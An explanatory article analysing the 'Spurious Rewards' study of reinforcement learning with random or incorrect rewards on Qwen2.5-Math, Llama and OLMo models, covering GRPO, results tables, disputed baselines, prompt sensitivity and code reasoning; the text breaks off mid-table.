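# The "Spurious Rewards" results of Shao et al. (2025) on Qwen2.5-Math, Llama and OLMo

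## What did Shao and colleagues train, and what did they reward?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves a language model after its main training. The model answers questions with known answers, a program checks each final answer, and the training makes answers that pass the check more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method but rewarded wrong answers in some runs and gave rewards at random in others. A Qwen2.5-Math model still improved on competition mathematics in both cases. Its score rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Most models from other families did not show similar gains from spurious rewards.

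The fourteen authors, most of them at the University of Washington, made the paper public on 27 May 2025, according to co-author Nathan Lambert's post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* in the newsletter Interconnects. They posted a fuller version to the arXiv preprint server on 12 June 2025 and revised it on 25 February 2026. *Spurious Rewards* is in the programme of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In the June abstract, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism behind the gains from spurious rewards to future work. In the revised abstract, they propose a mechanism and add that such gains need not "reflect genuine capability improvements".

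### Why the reward was supposed to be right

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe and also has Lambert as its first author. Reinforcement learning on language models had mostly relied on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function, which returns a fixed positive number if an answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Others had already done this for mathematics alone, and *Tulu 3* extended it to tasks such as following precise formatting instructions.

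In this kind of training, the model writes all the answers itself, and only the reward brings in outside information about the solutions. The model therefore ought to learn the wrong thing from a wrong reward and nothing from a random one. In the accompanying blog post, Shao, Li and colleagues wrote that good supervision is conventionally considered essential.

Two results from spring 2025 had already cast doubt on that view. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on a single question. Its score on the MATH-500 test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score they got by training on 1,209 questions. Another group used no correct answers. Their method, TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), rewarded the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Shao and colleagues took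 this further by asking how little a reward could contain and still improve a model's score.

### The training algorithm

Shao and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. (Its first author is Zhihong Shao, not Rulin Shao of *Spurious Rewards*.) In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model, viewed as a set of probabilities over what to write next.

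For each question the current model writes 16 complete answers, or rollouts. Each rollout receives a reward of 0 or 1. The algorithm then subtracts the average reward of the 16 and divides by their standard deviation, which gives the rollout's advantage:

$$\hat{A}(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)-\bar r_x}{\sigma_x}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\bar r_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of the 16 rollouts earn a 1 and the rest earn a 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rewarded rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other twelve about −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a reward of 0 makes the model less likely to produce an answer if another answer in the group earned a 1. If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and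 the question has no effect on the model.

The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. Formally, the training adjusts the model to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\Big(\rho_t\,\hat A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon_c,\,1+\epsilon_c)\,\hat A\Big)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

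$$\text{with}\quad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model as the update changes it.
- $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model as it was when it wrote the rollouts.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over questions $x$ from the training set $D$ and, in the first term, over the answers $y$ that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ wrote.
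- $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens.
- $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and $\hat A$ is the advantage defined above.
- $\epsilon_c$ is the clipping threshold. The clip function returns $\rho_t$ itself between $1-\epsilon_c$ and $1+\epsilon_c$, and the nearer limit outside that range.
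- KL measures how far the model has drifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen reference copy, and $\lambda$ is the weight of that penalty.

Shao and colleagues set the clipping parameter $\epsilon_c$ to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote the rollout, and the rollout earned a positive advantage, the update can raise that probability to 0.6. Beyond that, the objective stops growing and the token gets no further push. If the advantage was negative, the update can lower the probability to 0.4. Clipping limits movement only in the direction the advantage favours, so if a token from a rollout with a positive advantage has fallen below 0.4, the update still raises its probability.

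Clipping has no effect on the first update after a batch of rollouts, because $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are then the same model and every ratio is 1. It can only affect later updates from the same batch. Shao et al. made several updates per batch, and their explanation of the random-reward result depends on clipping.

Their version of GRPO differs from the original in two ways. They set $\lambda$ to zero, which removes the KL penalty, because they considered drift less of a concern with verifiable rewards, they did not want a second influence on the model to complicate the analysis, and other researchers had reported better results without the penalty. Their stated objective also omits the division by answer length used in *DeepSeekMath*, although a derivation in their appendix includes it.

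### The six training signals

The main results compare six signals, all of them either 0 or 1 for each rollout.

| Signal | A rollout earns 1 if | Information about correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its final answer matches the dataset's reference answer | full |
| Majority vote | its final answer matches the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | partial: as good as the model's own consensus |
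| One-shot | its final answer matches the label of the single training question | full, but for one question only |
| Format | it contains at least one non-empty `\boxed{}` | none directly |
| Incorrect label | its final answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | negative |
| Random | a draw with probability 0.5 comes up 1, whatever the text | none |

Shao and colleagues call the majority-vote and format rewards "weak" and the incorrect-label and random rewards "spurious". They don't use these terms strictly, and their introduction also counts the format reward as spurious.

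For majority vote, the model labels the whole training set once, before reinforcement learning begins. TTRL instead recomputes the vote as the model changes and trains on the test questions (without their answers), so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

The one-shot signal uses a question that Wang and colleagues called π₁, which is to find the wind's velocity from its pressure on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2048, or about 12.7. Shao and colleagues describe the label, 12.8, as correct. Before any training, the small Qwen model that Wang and colleagues studied answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%. Wang and colleagues had picked the question because that model's accuracy on it varied unusually widely in an earlier training run. Shao and colleagues used it for every model, since searching for the best example for each would have taken too much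 computation. They also dropped a term in Wang's objective that encourages varied answers, which may have lowered their results. Their general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the version that Wang and colleagues released scores 71.2%.

The format reward gives full marks to any response with a non-empty `\boxed{}`, even if the answer inside is wrong. `\boxed{}` is a LaTeX command that draws a frame around a result. Qwen2.5-Math's standard prompt asks for the final answer inside one, so the reward measures only whether the model followed that instruction.

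For the incorrect-label reward, Shao and colleagues took the majority-vote labels, kept only the questions where the vote was wrong, and rewarded rollouts that reproduced that wrong answer. Correct answers and other wrong answers earned 0. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a later critique, lists a simple inverted reward, 1 for every incorrect answer, as a separate condition. The incorrect-label reward still carries some information, because the rewarded answers are plausible ones and a rollout must state a final answer that the checker can read. The incorrect-label runs also use only a subset of the questions, presumably harder ones for the model, so the reward is not quite the only difference between them and the ground-truth runs.

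As Lambert pointed out in Interconnects, random reward is the only signal in the set whose advantages are independent of what the model writes. The updates need not be small, though. With 16 rollouts and a reward probability of 0.5, a typical group splits about evenly, and the advantages come out near +1 and −1. A question produces no update only if all 16 draws agree, which has a 1 in 32,768 chance. Random training therefore skips almost no questions, while ground-truth training skips every question for which the model's 16 answers are all right or all wrong.

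### Data, settings and tests

The training questions come from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 problems with answers, according to the model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*. Luo, Tan and colleagues assembled the collection from two American school competitions, the AIME (1984 to 2023) and the AMC (before 2023), and two existing datasets, Omni-MATH and Still.

At each step, the model answers each of 64 questions 16 times, producing 1,024 rollouts. Training splits these into eight mini-batches of 128 and updates the model after each. The learning rate is constant at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The main results cover 300 steps, so a run uses at most 19,200 questions, less than half of DeepScaleR. One run took about 24 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, or 192 chip-hours, while Luo and colleagues used 3,800 chip-hours to train their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. These experiments are small for the field,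 and Shao and colleagues limit their claims about what RLVR does to roughly this scale.

The main test is MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model answers each problem once, so one problem is worth 0.2 points. Shao and colleagues also report scores on the AMC and the harder AIME exams of 2024 and 2025, averaged over eight attempts at each question. Each AIME exam has only 30 questions, and they warn that differences of less than about two points there may mean nothing. No model in the study can have seen the AIME 2025 questions in training, because they appeared after all the models were released.

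Two scoring details matter when comparing these results with other work. A run's final score is an average over its last ten training steps, while the baseline is a single measurement. The Qwen2.5-Math models used their standard system prompt, while all the other models had none.

### The ten models

Shao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its smaller sibling Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (the number gives the parameters in billions), and then repeated the training on eight more models:

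- Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, general-purpose models from the same developer, Alibaba
- Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, from Meta, each in a base version and an "Instruct" version that Meta had further trained to follow instructions
- OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and OLMo 2 7B SFT, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on instructions

Shao and colleagues included OLMo partly because its training data are public, so that later researchers could trace where a behaviour came from, which nobody outside Alibaba can do for Qwen.

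Most open research on RLVR in 2025 used Qwen2.5-Math. The weights were free to download, a 7-billion-parameter model was cheap enough to train many times, and it was strong at mathematics from the start. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes a series built for mathematics and trained partly on mathematical text written by an earlier Qwen model. As Lambert noted, RLVR also produced its largest gains on this family, which made it attractive for testing new methods. Shao and colleagues cite ten recent papers that drew their conclusions from experiments centred on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

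## How much did each reward raise the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B?

Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, and all six training signals raised that score. The second column of the table shows the gains after 300 steps, as Shao and colleagues reported them in June 2025. The final scores are those gains added to 49.4%.

| Signal | Gain, June 2025 (points) | Final score | Score at step 150 | Gain, May 2025 (points) |
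|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | +29.1 | 78.5% | 78.2% | +28.8 |
| Majority vote | +27.1 | 76.5% | 76.4% | +26.5 |
| One-shot | +26.0 | 75.4% | not given | +24.4 |
| Incorrect label | +24.1 | 73.5% | 73.6% | +24.6 |
| Random | +21.4 | 70.8% | 65.0% | +21.4 |
| Format | +13.8 | 63.2% | 71.4% | +16.4 |

A reward for wrong answers came within 5 points of the ground-truth run.

### The time course

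Most of the improvement came early. Every signal except one-shot produced a clear rise within the first 50 steps, in which the model saw at most 3,200 questions. By step 150, the ground-truth, majority-vote and incorrect-label runs had nearly reached their final scores.

The other two runs kept changing in the second half of training, when random gained another 5.8 points and format lost 8.2. Format was ahead of random at step 150 but behind it at step 300, so their order in the headline figures depends on when training stopped. The step-150 scores come from a single saved copy of the model and the final ones from ten-step averages, but that probably doesn't account for differences this large.

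The May figures come from the first release of the paper. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote them in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), a critique of this paper and six others. Shao and colleagues captioned their main chart as showing accuracy after 150 steps in May, then changed the caption to 300 in June. The May gain for ground truth matches the June paper's step-150 score exactly, but the gains for random and format do not. At step 150 in the June paper, the random run was up 15.6 points, compared with 21.4 in May, and the format run was up 22.0, compared with 16.4. For those two rewards, the May numbers look more like results from later in training, although a different run could also explain the mismatch. The abstract of the February 2026 revision keeps only the gains for ground truth and random, both unchanged.

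### What a test of 500 problems can separate

Another 500 problems of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error,

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ the number of problems. It is 2.2 points at a score of 49.4% and 1.8 points at 78.5%, and the 95% margin is about twice as wide, or roughly 4 points either way. When two scores are compared their errors combine, and the margin grows to between 5 and 6 points if the errors are independent.

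Every gain in the table is well outside that margin, including the 13.8 points for format, and so is the 7.7-point lead of ground truth over random. The differences between ground truth and majority vote (2.0 points), ground truth and one-shot (3.1), and incorrect label and random (2.7) are too small to distinguish from noise. The 5.0-point difference between ground truth and incorrect label is borderline. Because all the models answered the same 500 problems, comparisons between them are more precise than the formula suggests. If exactly one of two trained models was right on 100 of the problems, the margin would shrink to about 4 points, and the 5.0-point difference would fall outside it. Checking this would require each model's results on the individual problems.

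This calculation covers only the choice of problems, not variation between training runs or differences in hardware. Shao and colleagues did repeat the random-reward training with several random seeds and found consistent gains. In the instructions for their code, they name one type of Nvidia chip for reproducing the MATH-500 evaluation exactly and another for matching the scores in their training logs.

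### The smaller model and other reward probabilities

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started lower, at 36.2%, and also improved with every reward. With random rewards, its MATH-500 score began to rise only after about 100 steps, and its AMC score rose by just 4.9 points. The rewards that changed the model's style of reasoning raised its MATH-500 score by an average of 28.5 points, compared with 23.5 for the 7B model at step 150.

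Shao and colleagues also varied the probability that the random reward was 1, trying 0.7, 0.3, 0.001 and 0 besides 0.5. With a probability of 0, the model did not change, as expected. All the other settings raised the MATH-500 score by 15 to 20 points after a period of drift, though at different speeds. Shao and colleagues call these gains comparable to those from ground-truth training, which somewhat overstates them, since ground-truth rewards raised the score by 29.1 points.

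The result for a reward probability of 0.001 is the strangest because rewards are so rare. On average, about one of the 1,024 rollouts in a step earns a reward, and in more than a third of steps none does. When one rollout in a group of 16 is rewarded, its advantage is about +3.9 and the other fifteen each get about −0.26. Over the 250 steps that Shao and colleagues plotted, only about 256 randomly chosen answers had a positive advantage.

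### Harder competitions

The text of the June paper reports AMC gains of 13.8 points for format, 24.1 for incorrect label and 21.4 for random. These figures are identical to the MATH-500 gains, and the range given for majority vote and ground truth, about 27 to 29 points, also matches MATH-500, so the numbers were almost certainly copied by mistake. The paper's AMC curves do rise with every reward, but these figures are not reliable as AMC results.

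On the 2024 AIME exam, the ground truth reward raised the score by 15.3 points, the format reward by 10.3, and the incorrect label and random rewards by 10.2 each. Ten points is three more questions solved. On the 2025 exam, whose questions appeared after the models' release, ground truth kept a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues write that the gains from spurious rewards "largely vanish" there. They suspect that the newer questions are less similar to what Qwen learned in its original training. The rival explanation is that Qwen's training data included questions from the older exam. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, concludes that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

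However, the 2025 exam is too imprecise to measure small changes reliably. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-tested many published models under uniform conditions and found that the random seed and sampling settings can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points. The whole range from −0.4 to +4.5 is therefore compatible with either no effect or a small one. In their tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B without reinforcement learning scored 15.6% on the 2024 exam and 6.6%, or about two questions out of 30, on the 2025 exam.

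Their table also includes Oat-Zero-7B, which another group trained from the same Qwen model with ordinary RLVR. It scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 but only 6.7% on AIME 2025, so ordinary rewards can also produce a gain that disappears on AIME 2025.

### Was the starting score too low?

All the gains so far are measured from a starting score of 49.4%, which is disputed. Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores in seven popular papers with official or standardized scores for the same models, and found most of the papers' scores too low. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 they used 64.3%, a figure from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much mathematics scores depend on prompts, sampling settings, seeds and hardware. Prabhu is an author of both works. If better test conditions alone can raise the model's score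 to 64.3%, part of the apparent gain from training may only be practice at the test's format.

Measured from 64.3%, the gains look like this:

| Signal | Final score | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| One-shot | 75.4% | +26.0 | +11.1 |
| Incorrect label | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
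| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

In the last column, the format reward no longer shows a gain, and the gain from the random reward only just exceeds the margin of error. But that column takes the starting score from one evaluation and the trained scores from the other. Test conditions that raise the untrained model's score might also raise the trained models' scores, in which case the true gains would be larger. The column gives a lower bound on the gains, provided those conditions would not lower the trained scores.

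Soon after the critique appeared, one reader objected that the evidence was equally consistent with an evaluation that adds a flat 15 points to every model, before and after training. The reader also found 49% believable, because Qwen's own report gives 55.4% for this model on the MATH test, even with four worked examples in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% is for the full MATH test, not MATH-500, and that two other papers had measured 64.8% and 63.6% on MATH-500. Their first point is weak because MATH-500 is a random sample of the full test, and the score on 500 problems should be within about 4 points of the full score, not 9 points away. The difference more likely comes from how each group ran the test.

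On the main objection, Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should re-test all the models in one setup, but as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained models. By mid-June 2025, the *Spurious Rewards* blog linked to that paper's models. Chandak and colleagues also held that their central point didn't depend on such a test, because if a change of settings can produce the higher score, it is doubtful that the training improved reasoning.

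### What the prompt alone can do

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from an appendix to the June paper, where Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts. In the table, "readable" means that the grading program could find a final answer.

| Prompt | What it adds to the question | Readable answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | a system prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer | 78.9% | 49.4% |
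| Math Problem | the label "Math Problem" | 72.1% | 55.8% |
| Sober | detailed instructions on the form of the last line, from Hochlehnert and colleagues | 93.1% | 61.6% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | the same request as the default, placed after the question | 85.4% | 63.2% |
| Lorem ipsum | a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin | 84.1% | 68.8% |

The main experiments used the default prompt, which gave the lowest score of the five prompts. With the Sober prompt, the model reached 61.6%, within sampling error of the critics' 64.3%, so the prompt alone accounts for most of the disputed 15 points. The SimpleRL-Zoo prompt contains the same request as the default, but the two differ in where the request appears and in a stock line about being a helpful assistant. Switching from the default to the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt raised the score by 13.8 points, the same gain as 300 steps of training with the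 format reward.

The lorem ipsum prompt added 19.4 points without any training. With this prompt, the untrained model scored 2.0 points below the final score of the random-reward run, a difference too small for this test to detect. Shao and colleagues caution that the result mostly shows how sensitive the model is to its prompt, since other randomly picked filler texts did not always help. The Spurious Rewards team added in a blog post that this sensitivity makes baselines differ between papers and absolute scores hard to compare.

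Unreadable answers explain part of the low default score. If they all count as wrong, the model was right in 62.6% of the answers that the program could read. At that rate, making every answer readable would raise the score from 49.4% to 62.6%, close to where the format run ended. Readability isn't the only factor, though, because the Math Problem prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default and still scored 6.4 points higher, and the format run had reached 71.4% before it declined.

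Shao and colleagues then trained the model under each prompt with ground-truth, format and random rewards. They report that the runs with the default, Math Problem and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts converged to similar scores, and they present this as a sign that their findings are robust. Because the prompts give different starting scores, the gain depends on the prompt. If ground-truth training ends near 78.2% under all three, as it did at step 150 with the default prompt, it adds 28.8 points under the default, 22.4 under Math Problem and 15.0 under SimpleRL-Zoo. The last figure is close to the 14.2 in the recomputed table. If the random-reward runs also converged, their gain at step 150 would fall from 15.6 points under the default to 1.8 under SimpleRL-Zoo.

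### Scores under matched conditions

The re-tests by Tu and colleagues suggest that a better evaluation would not raise all scores equally. They used one grading program and one family of prompts, and set out to average 32 attempts per problem. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 67.7% on MATH, which is higher even than the critics' figure. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the version that Alibaba itself trained further, scored 83.2%. If a better evaluation added 15 points to every score, the random-reward model would reach about 86% and the ground-truth model about 93%. It is hard to believe that 300 steps of training on random rewards improved the model more than Alibaba's full training did, so the increase is probably smaller for the trained models than for the untrained one. It could still be above zero, since one trained model from Nvidia scored 6.4 points higher on the AMC problems in the same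 re-tests than its developers had reported.

Oat-Zero-7B gives a rough idea of how much ordinary RLVR adds to this model under such conditions. It scored 79.2% on MATH, 11.5 points above the untrained model, which is a much smaller gain than 29.1 points. The two scores may not be fully comparable, because all of Oat-Zero's scores correspond to whole numbers of problems solved, which suggests they come from a single attempt rather than an average of 32. Tu and colleagues did not test the models from *Spurious Rewards*.

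The discrepancy is even larger for the 1.5B model. Tu and colleagues measured its score before training at 66.7%, while Shao and colleagues started from 36.2%. The higher figure is surprising, since it is only a point below that of the 7B model. If it is right, the average gain of 28.5 points brought the small model to 64.7%, two points less than it could score with no training.

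## Why did Llama and OLMo models not gain in the same way?

With other models, the result depended much more on what the reward measured. The table shows how MATH-500 scores changed over 300 steps for three models that Shao and colleagues trained on the same questions with the same settings.

| Model | Score before training | Signals that raised it | Remaining signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | all six, by 13.2 (one-shot) to 34.4 points | none |
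| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% | ground truth and majority vote, by just over 7 points each | no gain above 0.4 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0% | ground truth, by 15.5 points | no gain above 0.4 points |

Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, behaved much like Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The margin of error when comparing two scores at this level is about 6 points. Llama's two gains only just exceed it, while OLMo's gain is far larger. One of the remaining spurious rewards lowered Llama's score by 11.5 points.

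Majority vote may have failed on OLMo because the labels come from the model itself. When a model solves 9% of the test problems, its most common answer will often be wrong, so majority vote is not very different from the incorrect-label reward. Lambert suggested something similar in Interconnects, writing that majority vote can work for models such as Llama but may depend on how reliable the model is to begin with.

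The smaller and fine-tuned variants mostly behaved like other models in their families. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved with every reward except random, and both OLMo models improved significantly only with ground truth. Smaller models benefited less from spurious rewards, and Shao and colleagues suspect that larger models retain more from pretraining that such rewards can bring out. They also trained three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers, probably because the earlier training had already achieved the easy gains. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B gained a little from ground truth, much like the Llama model it came from.

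### The other starting scores

The dispute over Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score applies to Llama too. Meta's published score for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the MATH test is 51.9%, 15 points above the 36.8% that Shao and colleagues measured. Their Llama model reached only about 44% after ground-truth training, so the training may have regained some of the points lost to the test conditions. They gave these models no system prompt and no instruction to box the answer. The paper also lists exactly 36.8% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

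The OLMo figure is harder to check. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the successor to OLMo 2, gives 30.1% on MATH for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, but that model had much more training than the base model that scored 9.0%. The base model's low score is probably not due only to unboxed answers, since rewarding the model for boxing its answers did not raise the score.

Low baselines make the gains in the table less certain, but they don't explain why spurious rewards failed on Llama and OLMo. If anything, a model that scores low because of the test conditions has more room to improve easily.

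### Code reasoning

Shao and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the models solved problems before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, although it wasn't asked for code and had no way to run it. They call this code reasoning.

One test question was to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model wrote a short program that applies the distance formula, and then the line "output: 10.816653826391969". It predicted every digit of that output without running the program, and all of them are right. It then worked out the exact form, 3√13. By comparison, Lambert reported that OpenAI's o3 got about eight decimal places right without running code, while a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model went wrong at the fourth.

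Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time. For answers without code, the paper gives 28.0% in its introduction and 35.0% in a table. Only the lower figure fits the overall score:

$$0.650\times 60.9\%+0.350\times 28.0\%=49.4\%$$

With 35.0%, the total would be 51.8%. Since 35.0% is also the share of answers without code, someone probably copied it into the wrong cell. The same calculation reproduces the baselines of the other three models that wrote code.

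| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The two Qwen2.5-Math models were more accurate when they wrote code. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo 2 7B SFT wrote code almost all the time but were less accurate with it, so Shao and colleagues call them "Bad-Code" models. The Llama models, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote none. On this account, a spurious reward strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, and the score rises only if that tendency leads to right answers. Llama and OLMo 2 7B had no tendency to write code that the reward could strengthen, and OLMo 2 7B SFT had one that made its answers less accurate.

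However, the comparison for OLMo 2 7B SFT includes very few answers without code. If 98.0% of its 500 answers contained code, only ten did not, and four of those were correct. Each model's own output also determined which questions were answered with code, so some of the differences in accuracy may come from the questions rather than the method.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing code depends on how a question is worded. The model wrote a Python function when asked for the base-six equivalent of 999, and did the same when Shao and colleagues changed the number. When they asked instead how to write a quantity of 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5, the model still treated it as a base-six conversion but solved it without code. They infer that the model's original training data contained many questions in the standard wording paired with solutions that used code.

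### How the answers changed during training

The share of answers containing code rose to about 90% within 15 steps with every reward except random. With random rewards, it rose more slowly and eventually reached 95.6%. By step 150, the shares in the different runs had diverged.

| Signal | Answers with code at step 150 | Score at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 47.4% | 78.2% |
| Majority vote | 72.4% | 76.4% |
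| Incorrect label | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| Format | 93.2% | 71.4% |
| Random | 82.0% | 65.0% |

The run trained on ground-truth rewards scored best and used the least code. Its code reasoning first increased, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that correct rewards taught the model something. Within a single run, more code went with a higher score, but across the five runs roughly the opposite held.

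To find out where the gains came from, Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 questions by whether the model used code before and after training. For each group, they divided the net increase in correct answers by the increase over the whole test. Averaged over the five runs, the shares were:

- 58.3% from questions where the model switched from words to code
- 21.4% from questions it answered in words both times
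- 11.6% from questions it answered in code both times
- 8.6% from questions where it switched from code to words

The average gain was 23.5 points, of which 13.7 came on questions where the model switched to code. Another change at the same time, such as clearer final answers, could have produced some of these new correct answers.

A rough calculation also suggests that more frequent use of code doesn't fully explain the gains. If the model had used code on every question and kept its original 60.9% accuracy with code, its score would have risen by only 11.5 points. The random-reward run ended at 70.8% and the incorrect-label run at 73.5%, so the trained models must also have become more accurate when using code, when not using it, or both.

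Qwen2.5-7B changed in the opposite direction. Ground-truth, majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards all made it write less code, and 93.9% of its average 30.6-point gain under these rewards came from questions where it switched from code to words. This fits the idea that training can shift a model towards its better method, but it fits less well with the idea that spurious rewards strengthen a model's most common habit, because Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers before training.

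Qwen2.5-1.5B is another problem for this explanation, because it never wrote code before training yet improved with every non-random reward. It scored 3.0% before training, so it may mostly have learned to give answers in a format the grading program could read.

### Forcing and forbidding code

To test whether code reasoning caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues did no training and instead made the models begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

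| Model | Change (points) | Score with the Python sentence | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 60.4% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.2 | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | −2.8 | 18.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 22.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −21.6 | 15.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | −28.6 | 8.2% | 36.8% |

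The large losses for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B support the claim that code helps only models that are good at it. The gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weaker evidence, because *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* also reports that the paragraph of placeholder Latin described in the previous section raised the same model's score by 19.4 points. When a model is this sensitive to its prompt, an improvement after adding a sentence about Python doesn't show that Python caused it.

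In a second test, Shao and colleagues trained the models with a reward of 1 for any answer containing the word "python" and 0 for all others. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the Python sentence, while the other models showed limited improvement.

The third test did the reverse. An answer earned a reward only if it met the original condition and did not contain the word "python". If code reasoning were the whole explanation, this ban should have removed the gains from weak and spurious rewards:

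- With the format reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved.
- With the incorrect-label reward, it improved on MATH-500 as much as before. Its gains on the AMC and AIME competitions were smaller but did not disappear.
- With ground truth, it still improved.

The code account predicts the format result, but the incorrect-label result shows that a spurious reward can raise the MATH-500 score without increasing the use of code. Shao and colleagues suggest that a spurious reward may also bring out other useful habits, such as less repetition. When they rewarded answers only for not repeating any string more than ten times, both Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 and AMC, and the other models did not. The published results of the ban do not include the random reward, whose effect is the hardest to explain.

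The ban on Python also produced one of the few cases in which OLMo gained from a weak or spurious reward. The format and incorrect-label rewards lowered the score of OLMo 2 7B SFT when used alone, but raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points when combined with the ban. The model could already reason better without Python, and training could strengthen that method once the reward stopped favouring bad code.

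Together, these tests are good evidence that more code reasoning can improve Qwen2.5-Math and that it contributed to the gains in the main experiment. They don't show that it was necessary for those gains, or explain why a reward that doesn't depend on the text would lead a model to write more code.

### An OLMo model that did gain from random rewards

More than a year later, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) found that OLMo's response to random rewards depends on the stage of its development at which they are applied. The Allen Institute for AI publishes saved copies of OLMo 2 7B from throughout its original training. Mao and colleagues took copies from pretraining, which uses mostly web text, and from mid-training, which uses a smaller, selected mixture with more task-focused material. They trained each copy for 500 steps on newly generated school arithmetic problems,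 with either correct or random rewards.

| Stage of OLMo 2 7B | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | +0.4 | +0.5 |
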